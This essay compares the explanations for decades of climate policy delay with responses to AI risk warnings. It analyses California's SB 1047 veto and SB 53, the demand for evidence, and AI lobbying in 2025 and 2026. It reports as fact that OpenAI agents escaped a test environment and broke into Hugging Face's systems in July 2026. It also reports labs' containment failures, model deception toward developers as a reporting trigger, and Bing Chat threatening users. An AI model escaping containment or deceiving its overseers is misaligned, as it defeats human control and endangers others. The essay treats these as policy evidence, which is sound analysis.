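# Which explanations of climate policy delay carry over to warnings about advanced AI

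## Why climate warnings took decades to become policy, and how to test the same explanations on AI

Human-caused climate change is the best-known case of a scientific warning that governments were slow to act on. Scientists gave them a usable estimate of future warming in 1979, but the first treaty requiring countries to cut emissions did not take effect until 2005. Historians, economists and campaigners have offered several explanations for the delay. Since 2023, people who worry about advanced AI have used most of these to explain why their own warnings have produced fewer rules than they wanted. Each explanation carries over only if the cause it identifies is also slowing AI policy, so each needs to be tested separately.

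"Delay" means the time between a warning that a scientific or expert body takes seriously and a binding rule that responds to it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them.

### The climate record, 1979 to 2015

In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office had asked the US National Academy of Sciences how reliable existing predictions of warming were. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The scientists had looked for an overlooked effect that would reduce the warming to almost nothing, and found none.

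They also explained that the oceans absorb heat and could delay visible warming by decades. By the time thermometers showed it, a good deal more would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's climate board, therefore warned in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

An earlier warning came in the 1960s, when President Johnson's advisers traced the rise in carbon dioxide to fossil fuels but could not say how many degrees of warming would follow (Rahmstorf, 2015). The 1979 range is a better starting point because it gave governments a numerical estimate of warming.

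On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. His testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), put the warming at about 0.4°C above the 1950 to 1980 average. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about 1 percent of the time, so he was 99 percent confident that the trend was real. He was more cautious about the pattern across seasons and regions, where the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge". Within weeks, according to Craig (2008), several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, had promised to rally other countries.

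The bills did not lead to limits on emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, issued its first report in 1990. In 1992 governments adopted a framework convention with a shared aim but no binding national limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrial countries. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, which had been the largest emitter when the talks ended. Nearly every country takes part in the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The delay from Charney's estimate to the first binding limits in force was therefore twenty-six years, and longer for the United States.

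### AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

The AI record is much shorter.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and begins to warn about the technology in public. At the end of the month leading figures in the field sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
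- October 2023: Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, says that the world must take AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis, and suggests a body like the IPCC, in remarks to the Guardian that Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* excerpts.
- May 2024: a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio issues the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.
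- July 2026: AI agents at OpenAI escape a closed test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- August 2026: by the 24th, as LawAI (2026) records, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute have all disclosed serious containment failures.
- September 2026: Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier". Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, reports both.

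The climate and AI records start from different kinds of document. Charney's group gave a range with an error bar, whereas the signatories of the extinction statement kept to twenty-two words because, as CJR's *Q&A* (2023) explains, they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The lengths of the two records are also hard to compare. Three and a half years after Charney's report it was early 1983, and nobody dates the failure of climate policy to that year. That AI warnings have gone some years without a full response is therefore weak evidence of policy failure, unless the technology moves so fast that a few years is already a long time. Anyone can, however, examine particular rules that lawmakers or officials proposed and what happened to them.

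### Five explanations for the lag

A demand for proof is the position that government should not act until someone has observed the harm or firmly established it. Most of the harm from greenhouse gases lay in the future, and the forecasts had wide error bars, so opponents of limits could always ask for more evidence. Because the oceans delay warming by decades, the evidence opponents wanted could arrive only after much of the damage had become unavoidable.

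Another explanation is that coal, oil and car companies had much to lose from limits on emissions, while the benefits would be spread thinly across billions of people, many of them not yet born. Companies with that much at stake have good reason to spend money on lobbying and casting doubt, and nobody on the other side has as much reason to spend money on a reply. The companies could also withhold what they knew. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), energy firms did not fully share their insights into climate impacts with policymakers or the public.

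National-security framing means judging a policy mainly by how it affects a state's strength against its rivals. A government that counts cheap energy as part of its strength will refuse limits its rivals do not share. Its rivals will reason the same way, so the treaty will be late or weak. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left developing countries without targets, though the senators' stated worry was more about the economy than defence.

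Party sorting happens when opinion on an issue comes to follow party membership. Once the leaders of two parties take opposite sides, legislators risk more by voting against their party than by ignoring scientists, and each new majority tries to undo what the last one passed. In the United States, party sorting can explain only the later part of the delay, because a Republican candidate promised action on climate in 1988.

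The last explanation is a lack of substitutes that provide the same service without the harm. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, according to Steve Newman's *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023). Without an affordable replacement for coal and oil, cutting emissions meant using much less energy. Voters would not accept that, so governments put off strict limits until clean power became cheap.

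In the climate case, these causes reinforced one another. Oil companies paid for some of the doubt that cautious officials then cited in good faith, and the lack of substitutes made every limit the companies were fighting more expensive. This makes it hard to say how much of the delay each cause produced.

### What it takes for an explanation to carry over

Asking four questions about one AI policy episode at a time can distinguish an explanation that works from one that merely sounds familiar.

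1. Does the condition behind the explanation hold for AI?
2. Do people behave as they did over climate?
3. Did that behaviour block or weaken a particular rule?
4. Does some other explanation fit the episode better?

An explanation carries over to AI when the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. Industry opposition, for example, would not carry over if AI companies had as much to lose as the oil firms had but did not fight a bill, or if they fought it and it passed unchanged.

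For the third question, whether a change weakens a bill depends on what the original rule was for. Lawmakers often begin with a substantive rule, which limits what developers may build, release or do with a system, and end with a process rule, which covers how developers work and what they must document or report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that when evidence is thin, the first aim of regulation should be to produce more of it, and a reporting duty does that. Still, if a bill began with a limit on release and ended as a duty to publish a document, it is fair to ask who got the limit removed and how.

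The fourth question matters because some rival accounts use none of the five explanations. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a failure of coordination, in which leading researchers issue warnings but voluntary pauses don't happen and investment grows rapidly. On that account, development would speed up even if everyone believed the warnings, because no company or country can risk stopping alone. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that international regimes have rarely come from foresight and have usually followed a disaster, as nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl. If so, delay is normal before a catastrophe and can happen without anyone obstructing policy. Bills can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as bad drafting or lack of time.

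A matching argument is not enough to show that an explanation of climate delay also applies to AI, as a guessing game in the paper by Casper and colleagues illustrates. They print three quotations with the subject blanked out and ask the reader to guess the source of each. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer, writing against climate action in 1990, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In a 2024 letter opposing a California AI bill, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that a precaution might be justified, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

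The resemblance is striking, but it answers only the second question. Whether a request for evidence is good advice depends on whether the danger is real, and the wording is the same either way. Singer was writing eleven years after Charney's group had published a range of warming estimates and two years after Hansen's testimony. Lofgren had no comparable estimate, so the condition may differ even where the wording matches. Her letter alone also doesn't show that it influenced the governor she sent it to. Casper and colleagues themselves call the people who ask for evidence a diverse group, and caution against judging them by quotations out of context.

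They also give a reason to take the fourth question seriously. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, calls for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. They count five of its seventeen signatories as having ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those five may have been sincere. But when the person demanding proof also stands to lose money from the rule, the demand alone doesn't show whether it comes from concern about the evidence or from a concentrated interest. Distinguishing the two takes other evidence, such as lobbying records or what the same person says when no money is at stake.

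### Who has compared the two fields

Hardly anyone who has compared climate and AI has run this kind of test. Most writers who make the comparison do so to advise campaigners or lawmakers, and they disagree about what to advise.

The most urgent version of this comparison is an essay from Resources for the Future (2026), an American research institute on energy and the environment, which calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that both risks are global, possibly irreversible and possibly catastrophic, but that the AI scenarios fall within years. The essay cites the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument about climate that a small chance of ruinous outcomes can justify strong policy by itself when that chance is hard to bound. It also draws practical lessons from energy policy, including that data centres should benefit the towns that host them, that the government should put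 part of any vast AI profits into a permanent public fund, and that planning for lost jobs should start early. It acknowledges that many good climate policies, including carbon prices, are still "resting on bookshelves". The paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that denial caused dangerous delays over climate and that AI will probably leave less room for delay, because temperature at least climbs gradually.

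Newman, a software entrepreneur, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about pace. He argued that climate policy moved after people had spent decades building organisations, winning politicians' trust and waiting for technology to make the policies bearable, so those worried about AI should "play the long game". He judged that the serious risks lay in the medium and long term, which was easier to believe in 2023 than after the summer of 2026. His list of differences between climate and AI has held up better. Unlike warming, AI risk cannot be measured. Safe AI is also unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal. But safety measures would cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system, and many people in the AI industry admit the danger, which few in the oil industry did.

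However, an article in Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, suggests that the largest AI companies ask for regulation partly in the hope of friendly rules that will burden their competitors. It traces weak AI governance to three things: power has moved from governments to private firms, most states fear driving innovation elsewhere, and the world is bad at collective action, with climate as the prime example. As a result, it argues, those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using that leverage. The article also borrows David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. Control is easy early on, when nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, but slow and expensive by the time they do. The Charney report described a similar problem with climate, in which the ocean delays warming, so waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late.

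A climate campaigner's essay of August 2026, *Notes from the other existential risk*, warns against counting on a crisis to force action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 brought no change in proportion to the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the view at Chatham House that disasters make regimes possible. The campaigner thinks a crisis leads to action only when a popular movement and ready-made ideas are there to use it, and that AI safety has the ideas but lacks the movement. The essay also notes that only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, whereas climate change involves billions of emitters, which ought to make AI easier to govern. But it adds that people expect AI to cure cancer, which nobody ever expected of fossil fuels, so the case for restraint is harder to make.

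Others name only one difference between climate change and AI. The Ethics Centre, an Australian nonprofit, says it is that thermometers, satellites and ice cores let everyone see climate change. Hinton, quoted in Fortune (2023), says the remedy is clearer for climate change, where you "just stop burning carbon", than for AI, where "it's not at all clear what you should do".

### What one comparison cannot settle

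Anyone who chooses climate as the model already knows that the warnings proved right. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) notes that forty years of observations bore out the predictions made in 1979. That success is much of the reason people still discuss them. Other warnings from the same year have not come true. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war". Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) collects that forecast and others like it, and treats the fear of AI as the latest example. Someone who started from Morgenthau's forecast would look for, and find, reasons why experts raise false alarms.

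So the comparison can't show whether the AI warnings are right. Lobbyists, rivalries and party loyalty can delay the response to a mistaken warning as easily as to a sound one, and delay does some good when the warning is mistaken.

A second difficulty would remain even if the AI warnings were certainly correct. Climate is a single case with a long delay, and all five causes were present for at least part of it, so we cannot tell from it which of them mattered most. The ozone layer is a useful check. Casper and colleagues, following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, list it among the disputes in which industry paid for doubt and called for more evidence. Yet governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, in 1987, ten years before Kyoto. Chemical companies had replacements for those gases within reach, while oil companies had none for oil. This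 suggests that substitutes affected the timing more than the campaign of doubt did, though two cases are very few.

Climate is also not the obvious comparison for AI. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not with climate. Their comparisons raise other questions, such as how governing something physical that inspectors can find differs from governing something that anyone can copy.

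## California's frontier AI bills and the demand for proof

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked for a law based on evidence. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which makes companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents but has no such ban. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so the state's choice of law affected much of the industry.

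### SB 1047 and the veto

The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and take reasonable steps against critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. That ban was a substantive rule, though much of the rest of the bill was procedural.

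Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of both bills, puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. The state attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

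OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In a letter to Newsom, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and also expressed concern about American competitiveness.

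In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to a large system doing something trivial. Neither objection is a demand for proof, and the first is a reason to want a wider law.

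Later in the message, Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed that month against "specific, known risks". Casper and colleagues quote him alongside Lofgren as someone who opposed the bill because nobody had yet observed the harm. That is a little unfair to Newsom, who was asking for better forecasts, a weaker demand than evidence that harm had already occurred. He also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

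### The report Newsom commissioned

The same month, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which appeared five days before the veto, called for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Li was one of its seventeen authors. Four more of the seventeen, including Rishi Bommasani, went on to work on the governor's report.

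*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any bill, but it defined evidence more broadly than opponents of regulation might have expected. It counted simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and comparisons with earlier industries, as well as harm that had already happened. The report pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

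They also thought that waiting would do harm, and gave the early internet as an example. Researchers had complained about weak security since at least the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that he meant only to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network it was too late to rebuild it on safer foundations.

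The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended rules that would produce more evidence: public disclosure, testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. It did not conclude that California should restrict AI models.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener built his second bill on those recommendations. It became the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

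| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; a public report on each new model |
| Safety measures | Shutdown capability, security, reasonable care | A published plan of the developer's own design, which it must follow |
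| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Oversight | New state board | Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish how they test for such risks and what they do about them, and they must follow the plan they publish. The law sets no standard for how good the plan must be, so a company with a weak plan can still comply.

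Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. An earlier version had required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Lawmakers also narrowed some of the incidents that companies must report to those in which someone has already been hurt. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage. As the law is worded, the developer has to report this only if the model used deception against the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The demand for proof is therefore part of the law itself, which does not require companies to report some near misses even though they are the kind of early evidence a reporting system ought to collect.

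Newsom's worry about small models can't explain why he vetoed the earlier bill but signed SB 53. SB 53 keeps the vetoed bill's computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised the same objection he had made in his veto, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model, but he still signed the bill. The California Governor's Office (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, promised "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation.

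By then, the evidence was also better and the bill was much less demanding. If weak evidence had been the only obstacle, better evidence should have brought the second bill closer to the first. Instead, lawmakers narrowed it to "address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. In September 2025, the trade groups' remaining complaints were about trade secrets, deadlines and a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and hardly at all about whether the danger was real.

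The demand for proof carries over to this episode but explains only part of it. It gave Newsom a respectable reason to reject a ban on dangerous releases, and the ban did not return after he received the expert study he had asked for. The later cuts look more like ordinary bargaining with an industry that wanted a lighter law. It is harder to tell how much the industry influenced the veto, because a governor's veto message includes only the reasons he is willing to state publicly.

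### Singer, the IPCC and the order of events

When Fred Singer argued against climate action in 1990, he described the science as "some facts, lots of uncertainty, and just plain ignorance", in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. The IPCC also acknowledged some uncertainty in its first report that year, expecting that it would take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect in the temperature record beyond doubt. The panel did not find a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995.

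But Charney's group had used physics and early computer models in 1979 to work out how extra carbon dioxide should affect the climate, without relying on detected warming. Anyone who wanted to see the effect in temperature measurements first had to wait sixteen years, while emissions continued and the oceans kept storing heat. The first binding limits took another ten years to come into force. Detection removed one objection, but other obstacles prolonged the delay, much as they did in California after the expert report.

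The climate record has a closer parallel to SB 53. The 1992 framework convention was a fairly early process rule that made countries report their emissions but set no binding limits on them. The reporting proved useful because countries needed a measured level of emissions before they could promise to cut them. The convention also let governments say they had acted. The text of SB 53 doesn't show whether the law will turn out to be a first step or a substitute for one.

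The lack of any AI estimate like Charney's makes Lofgren's request for evidence more reasonable than Singer's, and also harder to satisfy.

### Why the available evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. They object that the evidence people propose to wait for is a biased sample of the risks, because companies choose what to publish and researchers study what is easy to study.

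Microsoft launched an assistant called Bing Chat in February 2023, and it sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but chose not to publish an account of what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one. The energy company ExxonMobil did something worse. According to the California report, it publicly called projections of future warming speculative while its own researchers were making them with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent.

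How easily researchers can study a problem is also a poor guide to how much it matters. A laboratory test can show whether a model makes openly racist statements, and developers can train it not to, but it may still associate groups of people with different qualities in subtler ways that few tests detect. Rare disasters are even harder to study, because a good record can look like proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986.

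Industry funding could also bias the research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of the AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Another study found that only 2 percent of 100 prominent AI papers mentioned any possible harm. These figures show that bias would be easy, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. The parallel with oil is also incomplete, because much of the most alarming evidence in the California report comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which published it about their own models. Hiscott mentions a cynical explanation, that companies which play up the danger can present themselves as the only ones able to manage it. If that is right, the published evidence could overstate the risk as well as understate it.

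Casper and colleagues conclude that thin evidence can count against a substantive rule but counts in favour of a process rule. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. If nobody knows whether an ingredient is harmful, that is a fair, though not always decisive, reason to delay a ban. It is not a reason to delay the label, because a label is more useful when people know less about what is in their food.

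One argument for requiring companies to document risks is that they otherwise have a reason not to produce the evidence regulators are waiting for. Lawyers advise engineers not to write down the dangers they notice, since a written warning can lose the company a lawsuit. Under such a requirement, companies can't choose to leave risks unrecorded, and once the public and the courts can compare companies' documents, careless work becomes embarrassing or expensive.

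The paper lists fifteen measures of this kind. In its February 2025 comparison of countries, the United States had only one in place, a national AI safety institute. SB 53 has since added versions of at least six for companies under California law, including risk assessments, security descriptions and incident reports.

Developers may object that documentation leads to heavier regulation later. One answer is that this would happen only if the documents persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. I find no good reply to that in principle, but it means the companies' practical concern is valid. A company that expects the documents to look bad has good reason to fight even a cheap reporting rule.

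### The case for a high standard of evidence

Bommasani and his co-authors were more moderate than the phrase "demand for proof" suggests. In 2024 they already wanted more transparency from developers, early-warning tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps a registry of powerful models. They reserved their high standard of proof for laws that commit a government heavily, because a law based on a misjudged risk can do more harm than good. They also pointed out that nobody had solid evidence for the computing thresholds that determine which models a law covers. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds are crude, but argue that a badly placed threshold in a process rule only creates some extra paperwork for a few companies.

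Bommasani and colleagues' most useful idea is a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a proven harm, to responses chosen in advance. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appeared. Casper and colleagues find the milestones towards this blueprint "unworkably vague", and worry that others could use this to stall. The criticism is fair to the 2024 text, which names no capability and no response, but it would not apply to a blueprint that named both.

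Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set a tougher condition in December 2024. He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies and had opposed SB 1047, so he was not a neutral judge, but the idea of marginal risk is sound. The California report recommended it, and SB 53 applies it by excluding dangers from information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form. While the marginal risk is unknown, Casado would leave the rules as they are, whereas the California report would require companies to help find out what it is.

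Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasts of existential risk from AI are speculation presented as measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it may be too late by the time concrete evidence exists, but reply that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much on preparing for an alien invasion.

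This is a strong objection to any law that depends on a particular number. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because a governor who vetoes a bill has also judged the odds, even if he gives no figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own policy programme in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and favour resilience over control. Resilience here means defences spread across society, such as better-protected computer systems, that work no matter who builds the dangerous model. In the later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, they argue that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. They also admit that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience, and warn that if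 this continues, policymakers may be forced into drastic measures that cost more and work less well.

### Warnings that came too early

Some warnings about AI have been wrong, at least about the system they concerned. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

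The early claims about biological weapons are a more serious case. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training start a pandemic. Within an hour, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. But the exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added. RAND researchers made that comparison in a January 2024 study and found that teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet.

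Lofgren's remark about scientific evidence, later that year, was therefore a reasonable description of what researchers knew then, but it was soon out of date. By the spring of 2025, the California report notes, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists, and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were test results and precautions, not attacks, and answering test questions well is still some way from building a working weapon. Even so, two leading companies were by then working on an assumption that the evidence had not supported in early 2024.

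The alarm was false for particular models, and people who demanded proof were wrong to apply that finding to the models that followed. False alarms still do harm. They make the next warning easier to dismiss, and a law written around GPT-2 would have restricted something harmless. Although they are a poor reason to ignore a trend, they are a reason to prefer rules that are easy to reverse.

### Weitzman's argument about small chances

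Weitzman's case for strong policy against a small chance of ruin depends on how quickly the odds fall as the harm grows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a harm of size 100. The expected loss, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 5. If each tenfold increase in size makes the harm a hundred times less likely, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and then 0.05, and a government can safely concentrate on the ordinary case.

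But if each tenfold increase in harm is only five times less likely, the chances are 5, 1 and 0.2 percent, and the expected costs are 5, 10 and 20, so the least likely outcome adds the most to the total. Such a distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that climate risk may have one, because the evidence could not rule out very high warming. A cost-benefit calculation based on the best estimate of 3°C would then leave out most of the expected cost.

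Weitzman's argument conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's when applied to AI. They say that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe, so the estimates should not guide policy. Weitzman saw the inability to put an upper limit on that chance as a reason for caution. Which argument is more convincing depends on whether there is independent reason to think the danger is possible. Climate scientists based their worst cases on well-tested physics. The evidence for AI consists of test results, a few incidents and a good deal of theory, which is less than Charney had for climate change in 1979.

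The argument can also justify almost any expense against almost any imaginable disaster, and it can be used to oppose restrictions as well as to support them. If a drastic restriction had its own small chance of a terrible result, say by concentrating control of AI in a few hands or by blocking a cure for the next pandemic, that risk would count too. Weitzman's reasoning is a good answer to someone who dismisses a 1 percent risk as negligible, but it isn't enough to determine which law to pass or when.

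### When waiting is worth it

A simple case can answer the question of when. Suppose again that there is a 5 percent chance of a harm of 100, and that a rule adopted in time, at a cost of c, would halve the harm. The rule's expected benefit is then 5 percent of 50, or 2.5.

A government that acts now pays c whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits learns the truth first, and pays only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is just 0.05c. Waiting therefore saves 0.95c. But by then a share L of the preventable harm can no longer be prevented, which loses 2.5L on average. Acting now is better when

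2.5L > 0.95c, or L > 0.38c.

For a rule that costs 1, the government should act now if waiting would make more than 38 percent of the preventable harm unavoidable. For a rule that costs 0.1, the threshold is only 3.8 percent. This difference explains the preference for process rules when evidence is limited. A cheap reporting duty is worth adopting early even if delay would do very little damage, while an expensive ban can wait unless delay would do a lot.

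The result assumes that the rule costs the same now or later, and that the money cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be imaginary. It also assumes that society cares only about average outcomes, so it will not pay extra to avoid a disaster, and that the chance of the danger being real is 5 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, the rule costing 1 is not worth adopting on present evidence, because its expected benefit is only 0.5. The cheap rule is then worth adopting now only if waiting would forfeit at least about 20 percent of its benefit.

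The most generous assumption is that both rules halve the harm, because a duty to publish a safety plan probably prevents much less than a ban on dangerous releases. If the cheap rule prevented 5 instead of 50, its threshold would rise from 3.8 percent back to 38 percent, eliminating its advantage. The threshold depends on a rule's cost relative to the harm it prevents, so even a cheap law can be too weak to be worth hurrying for.

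The calculation also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If there is only a one in five chance that it does, and the government otherwise learns nothing and adopts the rule anyway, the threshold falls to a fifth of its former level, from 38 percent to 7.6 percent for the rule costing 1. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it should immediately adopt any rule that is worth its cost, because delay would only cause losses.

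A process rule can be useful even if it prevents little harm directly. If companies must report what they find, a government that postpones a ban is more likely to learn whether it needs one. California's choice of such a rule in 2025 makes sense for that reason, as long as the reports are informative. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature anonymised summaries of those incidents.

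## Industry money against AI laws in 2025 and 2026

California's lawmakers scaled back SB 53 to calm its opponents, as the theory of concentrated interests would predict. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group with much to lose from a rule often wins, even when the public would gain more than the group would lose.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and would be worth $3 billion to 330 million Americans, or about $9 per person. If $10 million of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, it saves each company $20 million on average, so any one of them would pay for all the lobbying even if the other four gave nothing. A citizen who gives $9 to support the rule makes no noticeable difference, and will benefit from the rule anyway if other people fund the campaign for it. Most citizens therefore give nothing,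 and that campaign may never raise any money, even though the rule is worth three times what it would cost the companies.

Olson's theory predicts who will spend. Whether the spending works is a separate matter, and much harder to establish.

### Lobbying in Washington

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has made the fullest count of AI lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, worked on at least one of these subjects in 2025. The annual number stayed close to 1,300 between 2020 and 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

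Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups were the clients in the rest.

These figures measure attention better than effort, because a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else all year. The total also depends on the search terms. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 774 organisations with AI lobbyists in 2025, while Public Citizen counted more than 1,000, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. The sums can also be modest. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose by nearly 70 percent in 2025, but only to nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets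 Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

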